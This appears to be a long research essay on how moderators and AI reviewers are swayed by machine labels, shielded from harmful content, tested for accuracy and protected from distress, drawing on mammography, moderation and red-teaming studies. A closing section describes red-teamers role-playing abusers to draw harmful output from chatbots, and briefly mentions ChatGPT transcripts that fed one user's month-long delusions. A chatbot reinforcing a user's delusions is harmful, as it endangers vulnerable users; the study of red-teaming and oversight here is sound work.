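Triage systems often label each item they send to reviewers, for example as "likely hate speech, 91 percent". These labels can cause automation bias, in which people follow a machine's suggestion even though checking for themselves would have shown it was wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard breast-imaging scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

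| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The study included only five experts, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from the society that published the study. The AI was simulated, and the figures compare readings made with right and wrong suggestions, not with unaided readings, so part of the gap reflects how much the right suggestions helped.

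A smaller experiment from July 2026 did compare assisted with unaided reading. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers used a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. For cancers the tool missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent without the tool and 39 percent with it. They also spent slightly less time looking at each point when they used it. But they did better with the tool on healthy scans it had wrongly marked, perhaps because they were used to dismissing its false alarms.

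If moderators react the same way, the absence of a label poses the greatest risk. They may check an item marked "violence" with some skepticism but barely look at an unmarked one.

### Verdicts, highlights and explanations for moderators

Professional moderators did much better in the most relevant experiment. Calabrese and colleagues had 25 Snapchat moderators each judge 2,400 posts in three formats. The first showed only the post. The second added the general rule the post had supposedly broken. The third was a structured explanation, highlighting the words that named the target and those that attacked it, and labeling each according to the policy.

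The general rule didn't affect speed. Structured explanations saved 1.34 of about 18 seconds per post (7.4 percent), and 84 percent of the moderators preferred them. Accuracy didn't change significantly, even on harmless posts that the system presented as violations. Each moderator saw about 80 such posts in each format, so this is decent evidence that professionals can resist wrong labels.

These results warrant caution for two reasons. First, people wrote most of the explanations because the best available model was too inaccurate. Second, 90 percent of the posts broke the rules, compared with only 8 percent of the queue in the worked example. Moderators might resist a false claim that a post breaks the rules but still accept a false claim that it doesn't, and this experiment couldn't test for that.

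Less experienced people are easier to mislead. In *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023), 454 online workers judged 30 posts, and some of the workers saw an explanation of the prejudice each post implied. On subtly hateful posts, explanations by experts raised accuracy by 7.2 points. *BiasX* reports a gain of 2.4 points with explanations by GPT-3.5, but the accuracies it lists imply roughly no gain. When GPT-3.5 called one hateful post harmless, only 39.8 percent of workers who saw its explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4 percent of those who saw no explanation. Both kinds of explanation added more than four seconds per post.

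The information shown on screen besides the verdict makes a large difference. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, 450 people without legal training had to say which German law an illegal post broke. Some saw one suggested law with a reason, while others saw arguments for and against several laws. Jain and colleagues tested different forms of help on the low-confidence sentences, and one group saw only the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, without its reasoning or verdict.

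| Experiment | What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a law | One verdict with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Choosing a law | Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| Checking facts | No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Checking facts | Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

In the legal task, results were 4.7 points worse with the arguments than with a single verdict when the AI was right, and 28 points better when it was wrong. On those figures, a single verdict gives better results only if the AI is right more than about 86 percent of the time. The median time was also longer with the arguments, at 236 seconds compared with 204.

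In the fact-checking experiment, quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and a verdict raised accuracy to 86 percent when the AI was right, but made people significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. People who saw a verdict with a confidence score also relied on it too much, although RSNA's release suggests showing the AI's confidence as a safeguard. After the workers had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full display with verdict and confidence made the workers less accurate overall. Experienced moderators may therefore need less help than a company expects.

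Other experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that people follow wrong advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied tutors and online workers. Wrong AI labels misled both groups, and highlighting the relevant text made no notable difference. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), offering a choice didn't solve the problem either. People who saw a model's top two answers still adopted the model's suggestion 61 percent of the time when it was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied how an AI that was right 75 percent of the time presented its advice. The results looked almost as if people had simply agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

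More agreement with the AI can be worthwhile if the AI is usually right, but a sorting model sends an item to a person because its confidence is low. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI was right about only 60.5 percent of the sentences it would have sent to people. Showing the reviewer the same model's verdict pulls them toward a judgment that was already uncertain.

Labels can also hide this problem from the company. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators who could see a model's suggested labels worked no faster, felt more confident and shifted toward the model's answers. When the researchers scored the model against those annotators' answers, it looked far more accurate than when they scored it against labels from unassisted people. A platform could likewise overestimate its classifier's accuracy if it tests the classifier against decisions by moderators who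 saw its scores.

Showing reviewers an AI verdict may make them less willing to admit doubt. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent of the time with it. When correct answers earned money, the figures were 39 and 7 percent. This matters because many moderation systems rely on reviewers to pass hard cases to a specialist. *Venire* (2024) instead predicts which cases moderators would disagree about and sends those to a panel.

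### Before or after the reviewer's own judgment

One precaution is to hide the AI's verdict until the reviewer has decided. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, and could then change them.

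Those who saw the AI's output first marked 71 percent of the findings it flagged, compared with 65 percent for those who decided first. On findings that experts usually agree about, the group that saw the AI first was right less often when the AI was wrong (62 versus 66 percent) and more often when the AI was right (96 versus 94 percent). Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 91 and 90 percent. Deciding first didn't take noticeably longer, though the groups were too small to rule out a difference.

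The radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5 percent of those where they disagreed with the AI. This protected them from its errors, but they also lost most of its help.

Pathologists were more flexible in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They gave an estimate, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. Researchers measure the shift as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

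A score of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its answer. The experts averaged 0.51, so they moved about halfway towards the AI's answer, and time pressure increased its influence. The radiologists may have changed less because they had to reverse a yes or no, while a pathologist could adjust a number. A moderator who rates severity from 1 to 5 could therefore be easier to sway than one who chooses between "keep" and "remove", especially with 15 seconds per video.

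Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's verdict also doesn't reduce their exposure, because they have to look at the item before the AI can help. It does protect their judgment on the items that triage has already sent to them. The system could save time by showing the AI's verdict only when it differs from the reviewer's, and the reviewer would then take a second look.

### What the EU AI Act requires

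Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It also requires measures that help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The experiments give little reason to think awareness is enough. Jain and colleagues warned workers in several places that the AI could mislead them, and many still followed it.

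The requirement won't apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the law's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. A 2026 amendment postponed both dates, as the law firm VdA explains.

Annex III doesn't list ordinary content moderation, so most platform classifiers probably fall outside Article 14. The annex does cover some police uses. It also covers systems that assign work based on employees' behavior or personal traits, which could include software that routes videos according to what a particular moderator finds upsetting.

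### Order, limits and breaks

Sorting a queue by score puts urgent threats first, but it also gives reviewers a run of severe material followed by hours of mostly harmless items. The few hard violations among those items arrive when the reviewer is tired and least expects them. It might be better to put true emergencies first and shuffle everything else.

Grouping similar items lets reviewers prepare for what is coming and keep one set of rules in mind. It also risks a contrast effect, in which one item skews how a reviewer judges the next. An hour of nothing but animal cruelty may also be harder to bear than the same clips spread over a week. No published experiment appears to have compared grouped and mixed queues for both distress and accuracy.

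A limit on distressing items per shift has better support, though the evidence, Spence and DeMarco's comparison of daily and weekly exposure, is indirect. The limit would also require more reviewers. In the worked example, 11 reviewers who took 400 items each would see about 32 harmful ones, so a limit of 20 would require at least 18 reviewers. The software can't reliably count the harmful items in advance, because they are among the items it was unsure about. It could instead count the items each reviewer confirms as harmful and switch the reviewer to other work at the limit.

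Routing can also take personal triggers into account. A moderator whose brother killed himself could ask not to receive suicide videos. The classifier will always miss some. If it recognizes 95 percent, the moderator will still see one in twenty without warning. Making such a request also means telling an employer something private, so letting moderators opt out of a category without giving a reason would help. Managers should check who takes on the extra work, since a few willing colleagues could end up with all of it.

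Breaks are common, but it is unclear what people should do during them. Cook and colleagues tried pictures of baby animals and landscapes, which brought no general relief, and the pleasant videos in the car-crash study worked only somewhat better. If mind wandering causes many of the misses in a dull queue, a break could improve accuracy even without improving mood. Nobody seems to have tested that with moderators.

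### What a warning label achieves

Many tools put a warning such as "graphic violence" in front of an item. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the experiments on such warnings. Warnings reliably made people more anxious beforehand and had no effect on how bad they felt once they saw the material. They also did not reliably lead people to avoid it, and some studies found that a warning made people more likely to look.

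These experiments didn't involve people who see hundreds of items a day, and moderators may use a warning in ways that other viewers can't, such as turning off the sound first. But the results give no reason to expect a warning to make the material less distressing. Of the 5,000 items in the original queue, 4,050 were harmless, so a warning on everything the filter flagged would be false 81 percent of the time. Reviewers would often brace themselves for harmless items, or learn to ignore the warning.

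A label's wording also matters. "Likely violation: graphic violence" gives a verdict, which encourages automation bias. "May contain blood" warns the reviewer without suggesting a decision, although reviewers might still be too relaxed about items with no warning.

A warning is most useful when the reviewer can act on it, by passing the item to a colleague, leaving it until after a break or blurring it before opening it. Having that choice probably helps more than the warning itself. If the reviewer has to open the item within 15 seconds regardless, a warning mostly adds a moment of dread.

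## When to open the original, and how to test that accuracy holds

A reviewer who sees a blurred picture, a softened comment or a summary can decide from that version or open the original, which takes time and may cause distress. Reveal controls kept people accurate in the blurring trials, but each participant chose when to use them. A company that wants both protection and accuracy needs a rule for when to open the original, and a way to test whether reviewers are still accurate.

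### Why a shielded view can't add evidence

Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, proved a general form of a theorem that limits how much any shield can improve accuracy. Suppose software turns one view of an item into another by a fixed procedure, which may include randomness, and has no other information about the right answer. Economists call the second view a garbling of the first. An ideal judge, who draws the right conclusion from any evidence without effort or distress, never decides better from a garbling than from the first view.

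A judge who has the original photograph could blur it and then decide as they would have from the blurred copy, so the original allows every strategy that the blurred copy allows, and usually more. The same is true of euphemisms and summaries.

The converse also holds. According to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an ideal judge prefers one view for every possible decision only if the other is a garbling of it. Blur removes edges that greyscale keeps but preserves the color that greyscale removes, so neither is a garbling of the other, and which filter is better depends on the decision. A reviewer who has to recognize a small badge needs greyscale, while one who has to tell blood from oil might do better with a light blur.

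Software can add evidence only by drawing on something outside the item. For example, a summary that mentions a user's three earlier threats contains information that the latest post doesn't.

### How a real reviewer could do better with less

Reviewers might decide better from a good summary than from the original, where they could overlook the decisive sentence because they are tired, don't know a code word or can't read the language.

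Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use Blackwell's theorem to make this point about explanations of AI predictions. If a person already has everything the model had, the model's prediction and explanation can't help an ideal judge. Anyone who expects them to help assumes that people use the evidence imperfectly. That assumption is reasonable, but only an experiment can show whether and how much a particular explanation helps. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

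Less evidence could also help when reviewers react to it with bias. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, studied people who consistently misjudge what evidence implies. His numerical examples can be applied to moderation. Suppose a post is initially equally likely to be a violation or harmless. Removing a violation earns 20 points, removing a harmless post loses 30, and leaving a post up scores zero. The reviewer should remove the post only if the chance of a violation is above 60 percent.

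An alarmed reviewer may overreact. If a shocking detail raises the true chance to 56 percent but the reviewer estimates it at 62.5 percent, they remove the post and lose about 1.9 points on average. A shield that hid the detail would prevent this mistake.

A numb reviewer may underreact to evidence, moving their estimate only half as far as they should. Suppose the originals show no sign, a moderate sign or a strong sign of a violation equally often, and the true chances of a violation are 0, 62.5 and 87.5 percent. After a moderate sign, this reviewer estimates 56 percent and wrongly leaves the post up. Now suppose a summary reports both moderate and strong signs only as "some sign of a violation". The true chance is then 75 percent, and the reviewer estimates 62.5 percent and correctly removes the post. They average 5 points per post with the summary and 4.6 with the originals.

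The summary helps here because it happens to offset the reviewer's bias. It could worsen the decisions of a colleague with a different bias, and a company can't tell from theory which bias its reviewers have.

### A rule for opening the original

Let p be the chance that an item is a violation, given the shielded view. Let M be the loss from missing a violation, F the loss from removing a harmless item, h the harm to the reviewer from seeing a violating original, and t the loss from the time it takes to open an original. M, F, h and t must be in the same units.

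Without opening the original, the reviewer can keep the item, at an expected cost of pM, or remove it, at an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Opening it always costs t, and it costs h only if the item turns out to be a violation. If the original settles the question, the reviewer should open it when

min(pM, (1 − p)F) > ph + t.

If M = 10, F = 2, h = 1 and t = 0.05, opening the item is better than keeping it without looking when 10p > p + 0.05, which means p is above about 0.006. Opening is better than removing the item without looking when 2(1 − p) > p + 0.05, which means p is below 0.65.

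| Chance of violation | Keep unseen | Remove unseen | Open | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.03 | 1.99 | 0.05 | Keep |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.90 | 0.10 | Open |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 0.35 | Open |
| 0.60 | 6.00 | 0.80 | 0.65 | Open |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 0.20 | 0.95 | Remove |

Doctors use a similar rule. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) recommended withholding treatment when a disease is unlikely enough, treating without a test when it is likely enough, and testing only when the probability is in between.

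Shielding prevents the most exposure to harmful material when items are almost certain to be violations. If the reviewer's distress counted for nothing (h = 0), the rule would be to open every original with p between 0.005 and 0.975. Counting distress hardly changes the lower limit but reduces the upper one to 0.65. For 100 items with p = 0.9, leaving the originals closed spares reviewers 90 violating items but causes 10 false removals. For 100 items with p = 0.05, it would spare them only five violating items.

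On many platforms, though, software already removes near-certain violations, so most of what remains in the queue may fall between the two limits, where the rule favors opening the original.

Partial reveals can help with some of these items. Suppose a blurred video has p = 0.8. Removing it unseen has an expected cost of 0.4, and opening it would cost 0.85. The reviewer first reads the caption, which costs 0.05 in time and causes no distress. Four times out of five the caption raises p to 0.95, and the reviewer removes the video at an expected cost of 0.1. Otherwise p falls to 0.2, and opening the video costs 0.25. The average cost, including the time to read the caption, is

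0.05 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.18.

The reviewer would see a violating video in only 4 percent of such cases. An interface should therefore reveal the least distressing evidence first and update p after each step. Treating each partial reveal as a yes or no could make reviewers stop too early. Mungan finds in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the medical rule recommends too little testing when it treats graded results that way.

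### Where the rule can go wrong

The estimate of p may be wrong. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 pictures a score of 0.9, but only 600 are violations. Reviewers following the rule would remove all 1,000 unseen, including 400 harmless ones. With the correct estimate of 0.6, they would have opened the pictures. A classifier can also be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for one language. Reviewers won't discover these errors unless someone opens the items.

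The rule also assumes that reviewers always judge correctly once they see the original. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a method of routing posts to reviewers that relies on the same assumption. In practice, people make mistakes even with the original in front of them. If they misjudge 10 percent of violations and 10 percent of harmless items, opening the original is less useful, and the range for opening shrinks to between about 0.03 and 0.46.

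Many decisions also involve more than keeping or removing an item, since a reviewer may have to ban the user, call the police or look for a victim. Suppose a video is 95 percent likely to be a violation, so a reviewer following the rule would remove it unseen. If one such video in 50 shows a child who is still in danger, and overlooking the child counts as 500 units of harm, removing the video unseen has an expected harm of about 10 units, compared with 1 for opening it.

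In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) found a related problem using a theoretical model of a rational person who receives AI advice and then decides how much more to investigate, when investigating takes effort. The advice never makes final decisions worse on average when only two states of the world are possible, but it can when there are three or more, because the person may become confident enough to stop before finding something important. For example, a summary that reads "graphic violence, clear violation" could be correct and still lead a reviewer to stop before discovering that the victim is alive.

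The harm h differs between people and probably changes with what they have already seen that day. *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024) simulates a queue in which each moderator has a personal threshold for finding a post toxic, and suggests tracking how many toxic posts each moderator sees and the most they see in a row. These counts would be useful for deciding who opens an item, but they shouldn't determine whether anyone opens it. Otherwise, a user's post that happened to reach a sensitive reviewer would be more likely to be removed without anyone viewing the original.

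Weighing distress against errors is an ethical choice, and the consequences fall on different people. The reviewer bears the distress (h), users and victims bear the errors, and the company pays for the time. Even in medicine, where doctor and patient want the same outcome, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that there is no agreed way to set the treatment threshold, which varies with the weight people give to each risk.

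Companies can check the weights by working out what they imply. With the numbers above, reviewers would remove an item unseen even if there were almost a 35 percent chance that it was harmless. A company that wants at most a 5 percent chance would need an upper limit of 0.95, which means setting F at 20 when h = 1 and t = 0.05. It would then be treating one false removal as 20 times as bad as one reviewer seeing one violating item. Reviewers and users could at least debate that comparison. Companies may also want a firm limit on daily exposure, so that a high enough weight on errors can't justify any amount of distress.

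### Testing for a small loss of accuracy

A company can test a shield by randomly assigning items to the shielded or the original display and comparing the decisions. Failing to find a statistically significant difference does not show that the shield is safe, though it is commonly read that way. Accuracy fell by 4.5 points with the blur slider that Das and colleagues tested, and although that drop was not significant, a loss of that size could matter a great deal.

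A non-inferiority test is more suitable. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept in return for a treatment's other advantages (Schumi and Wittes, 2011, *Through the looking glass*). The treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss stays within the margin. With a margin of 2 points, a shield would fail if the interval ran from a 1-point gain to a 6-point loss, even though the difference isn't significant. It would pass if the interval ran from a 0.5-point loss to a 1.5-point loss, even though the shield is almost certainly a little worse.

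Such precision takes many items. To rule out a 2-point fall from 90 percent recall, each arm of the trial needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02² ≈ 3,530

violating items. The 1.96 limits the chance of passing a shield whose true loss is 2 points to 2.5 percent, and the 0.84 gives a shield with no loss an 80 percent chance of passing. If a tenth of the queue breaks the rules, the trial needs about 70,600 items in all. Twenty moderators who each review 700 items a day could get through that in about a week. *HateBuffer* collected only 1,000 judgments of hateful comments per group.

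The calculation assumes that every decision is independent, but one careless reviewer can account for many misses. If each reviewer uses only one display, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of violating items per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same reviewer. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.05, each arm would need about 21,000 violating items. Giving every reviewer a random mix of shielded and original items avoids most of this increase, because the company can then compare each person with themselves. The disadvantage is that the originals may keep reviewers' sense of severity fresh, so a mixed trial can't show what happens after months of shielded work.

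The company also needs a margin for false removals. Otherwise a shield could pass because reviewers remove more of everything.

Counting errors requires knowing the right answers. One method is to insert items with settled answers, including cases that depend on a small detail. The test will be too easy if a panel keeps only the items on which everyone agrees. For ordinary items, a second reviewer can judge the original without knowing the first decision, and a third can settle disagreements. The second reviewer must see the original in both arms, because two people who look at the same blurred picture may agree only because neither can see a knife in it.

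Results also need to be split by type of content. Suppose 200 of the 3,530 violations are veiled threats, and the shield cuts recall on those from 90 to 60 percent and changes nothing else. Overall recall would fall by only 1.7 points. Testing every type to within 2 points would be impractical, but testing to within 10 points takes only about 140 violating items of each type per arm and would catch a failure like this one.

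Schumi and Wittes warn that anything that makes the two arms of a non-inferiority trial more alike, including carelessness, can make the trial easier to pass. In a trial of shielding, reviewers in the shielded arm could open every original, which would preserve their accuracy but leave them unprotected. The company therefore has to record how often reviewers open originals and how much they uncover.

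Small losses can also build up from one trial to the next. If a company compares each new shield with the previous one and accepts a loss of 2 percentage points in recall each time, recall could fall from 90 to 80 percent after five updates even though every shield passed its trial. The company can prevent this by comparing every version with review of the original material.

The Swedish MASAI trial, a large trial in breast cancer screening, shows how to test triage this way. Software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. This cut the reading workload by 44 percent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and may include ones the radiologists missed.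 HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which met the test for non-inferiority.

Interval cancers are discovered regardless of how well the radiologists judged the scan. Later reports from victims could provide a similar check in moderation, though many victims never report anything. The trial needed 105,934 women because such cancers are rare, with only about 82 in one group and 93 in the other. A platform testing for rare, catastrophic misses would need a similarly large trial.

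### Auditing what nobody opened

A trial covers a limited period, but slang, users and models keep changing. A company can keep checking what the shielded process misses by drawing a random audit sample and having it judged from the original material.

If an audit of 3,000 cleared items finds no misses, the true miss rate could still be about 0.1 percent, which would mean 10,000 violations among ten million cleared items. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of finding no misses is (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰, which stays above 5 percent until r reaches about 0.1 percent.

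The AI product's filter cleared 95,000 outputs, 50 of them harmful. An audit of 3,000 of these outputs would find an average of 1.6 harmful ones, and about one such audit in five would find none.

A company can learn more from the same effort by sampling suspicious outputs more heavily. Suppose 40 of the 50 missed outputs are among the 5,000 cleared outputs with the highest scores. If auditors check 1,500 of those and 1,500 of the other 90,000, they should find about 12 misses instead of one or two. They have to weight the results, since each audited output from the first group represents about three outputs and each from the second represents 60. The low-scoring group still needs checking because it contains the dangers the filter doesn't recognize.

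### Who sees the audit items

Audits of cleared items cause little distress, since nearly all the items are harmless. Audits of items that reviewers removed without viewing are much worse. If 90 percent of those items are violations, a sample of 300 would contain about 270. Thirty reviewers sharing the sample would see nine violations each, but a quality team of three would see 90 each. By using the small team, a company could report less exposure among its moderators while a few auditors saw far more than before.

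The accuracy trial has the same problem. It includes about 7,060 violating items, and first reviewers see half of them in full. If second reviewers open all 7,060, violating originals will be viewed nearly 10,600 times. Using items settled by earlier appeals or quality checks would avoid about two-thirds of these viewings.

No published trial appears to report how companies share out this exposure. A fair arrangement would count audit items towards the same daily limits as ordinary work, rotate the task and let people decline it without penalty. The company should also avoid passing audits to a contractor whose workers have less support or can't afford to refuse.

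### Following reviewers over months

Lewitzka and colleagues caution that their findings on blur and greyscale apply only to the period immediately after the task, and Das and colleagues didn't assess prolonged exposure either. A shield that has no effect on mood after half an hour might still reduce intrusions over a year. It could also become exhausting over time, even if it feels pleasant at first.

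To find out, a company would have to assign displays by reviewer rather than by item, because nobody can attribute a bad night's sleep to one picture out of 700. It could measure distress and secondary traumatic stress before the change and one, three, six and twelve months after it, with a week-long intrusion diary each time. Clinical interviews with some reviewers would show whether high questionnaire scores reflect illness. The company would also need to log how many originals each person opened.

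Some employers object to withholding a protection that might work. If a company plans to give the shield to everyone but can't do so at once, it can randomly choose which teams get it first and compare them with the teams still waiting. The comparison is fair only until the last team has switched.

To detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, a study needs about 250 people per group still taking part at the last measurement. If dropout is as high as in the TaskUs study, the company would have to start with about 600 people per group. That is more than most single sites employ, so several companies might need to pool their results.

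A larger starting group wouldn't correct the bias if the most distressed people left first. Outside researchers should therefore keep contacting people after they quit and count them in the group they were originally assigned to. The researchers should also hold the answers themselves, because reviewers who fear that a manager will see their scores have a reason to say they are fine.

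## Interfaces for people who review dangerous AI outputs

Most of the experiments on shielding used posts, pictures or clips that someone else had already made. People who review AI systems often have to draw the harmful material out of the model themselves. A red-teamer who wants to know whether a chatbot will coach a stalker has to write as a stalker would, read the answer and refine the next message. Even if software blurs the pictures a model returns, it can't shield red-teamers from the harmful material they have to think up.

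The material also never runs out, because a tester can run one prompt 500 times and get 500 different abusive replies. But one clear example is enough to prove a weakness exists. If the developer also wants to know how often the model fails, software can count the failures while a person checks a sample.

Chatbot conversations can be far longer than social media posts. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyzes one man's ChatGPT transcripts from nearly a month of delusions about saving the world. The transcripts contain more than a million words, which would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

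Some of the most dangerous output is not upsetting to read. Instructions for making a nerve agent can read like a chemistry textbook, so hiding part of them would not spare reviewers any distress and might remove the step they most need to see.

### Playing the abuser

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming, which they say requires an "antagonistic imagination".

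Pendse and colleagues collected no new data either. They broke the job into parts (playing a malicious user, anticipating harm, recording the output and starting again) and called this cycle "interactional labor". They then looked for professions with similar demands and examined how people in them cope.

| Profession | What it shares with red-teaming | What red-teamers could borrow |
|---|---|---|
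| Actors | Playing cruel or violent people | Routines for leaving a role, and talking afterwards about how it felt |
| Therapists | A stream of suffering that never ends | A varied caseload |
| Conflict photographers | Recording harm in detail | A personal exposure limit and a list of one's own warning signs |
| Content moderators | Reviewing harmful material repeatedly | Smaller pictures, no sound, and organized support from colleagues |

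The comparison with actors is the most useful because acting involves playing a role, which moderation doesn't. Some actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees began to have symptoms in their own lives. In research by Zhang and colleagues that the paper cites, red-teamers reported guilt, nightmares and constant alertness, and those who were better at the job felt worse about themselves. But red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. Neither result shows how common serious harm is.

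Pendse and colleagues also cite studies in which soldiers who had killed had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after the researchers accounted for how much violence the soldiers had seen. Killing is very different from typing to a chatbot. A closer parallel is a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, though weaker ones when she communicated only by text. This experiment makes it plausible that red-teaming is stressful during a session, but it doesn't show that the stress lasts.

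The borrowed remedies have also not been tested on red-teamers, and Pendse and colleagues call for trials. The evidence from moderators is mixed. In one survey, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were no less distressed, perhaps because people seek help when they are already distressed.

An interface can help testers step out of the roles they play. A remote tester may write as a child abuser and then message their family on the same laptop, without the separation an actor gets by leaving the theater. Pendse and colleagues suggest separate user profiles and chat applications for red-teaming. A testing tool could also give each persona its own name and end the session with a screen that closes the persona and hides the transcript.

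Automating the attacks would spare testers some role-play, but the remaining work may not be easier. Pendse and colleagues warn that people could be left with the material automated methods handle worst, which may be more extreme than what they see now.

### Who reads flagged conversations

At OpenAI, automated systems flag conversations that may break the rules, and trained staff review them along with the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behavior. According to OpenAI, these reviewers can dismiss a case, act on a violation or pass it on for deeper investigation, where mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult decisions. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described the reviewers of threats against others as a "small team".

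OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. That is more than 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Spending five minutes reviewing each person's conversations would take about 2,800 reviewers working 40 hours a week.

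People can read only a fraction of these conversations, and company policy determines which. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or distress. In August 2025 the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. By April 2026, human reviewers were also checking for signs of acute distress in teenagers, and the company may then alert their parents.

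Users who report harmful content may get no response. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers at the campaign group CCDH describe posing as a 13-year-old girl and reporting harmful content through OpenAI's form for EU users. Nineteen of their 20 reports got no response.

OpenAI's description of its review process lists limited access to user data, secure systems and confidentiality rules, which protect the people whose conversations are reviewed. It mentions no exposure limits, display settings or counseling for the reviewers, though the company may provide them. OpenAI's guidance on outside red-teamers does mention mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent, according to Pendse and colleagues. The history is not encouraging, given the low pay that Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* for outsourced workers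 who helped make ChatGPT less toxic.

Disturbing conversations can also reach people whose job isn't safety. Cox describes contractors who read a user's prompt, summarize what the user wants, and rate several possible replies. They are told to escalate anything with "potential safety concerns". But OpenAI filters personal information out of the conversations before contractors see them, and it acknowledges that the filter sometimes removes too much. If the filter deletes the name of an intended victim, a threat may look like fiction. When a contractor escalates a conversation, the safety team should get the unfiltered version.

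These reviewers may find their decisions harder to live with than the material they review. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the police about the future Tumbler Ridge attacker, and that management decided against it. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that investigators had recommended a referral and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that people on these teams know a single decision could stay with them for life.

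Pendse and colleagues describe moral injury as guilt and shame that can come from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something deeply wrong. Blurring can't relieve that, but an interface might help by having a second person judge each serious case, recording the reviewer's recommendation separately from the final decision, and telling the reviewer what happened. Moderators have said that learning they had helped someone was among the most motivating parts of the job, but they rarely found out.

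### Matching the display to the danger

No single display can suit all of this material. The following combination draws on the earlier experiments, but nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

| Danger | What the reviewer sees first | What the reviewer can open |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic or sexual images | A strong blur | One small area at a time |
| Hate and harassment | Softened text, with labels for slurs | The exact words |
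| Self-harm and violent threats | A timeline that quotes the key messages | The messages around each quotation |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | The full text, shown only to a cleared specialist | The user's related conversations |
| Actions by an AI agent | A summary | The recorded actions behind each sentence |

Heavily blurring images may work better for AI output than for social media posts, because a moderator often needs to know who posted a picture and why, while a red-teamer may only need to know whether the model drew something forbidden. When a detail matters, the red-teamer can unblur only that area. In a sexual image, for example, the face may show whether the model has copied a real person. Moderators told researchers that muting a video greatly reduced its effect, but red-teamers can't fully test a voice chatbot with the sound off. The tool could show a transcript first and play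 the audio only when tone matters.

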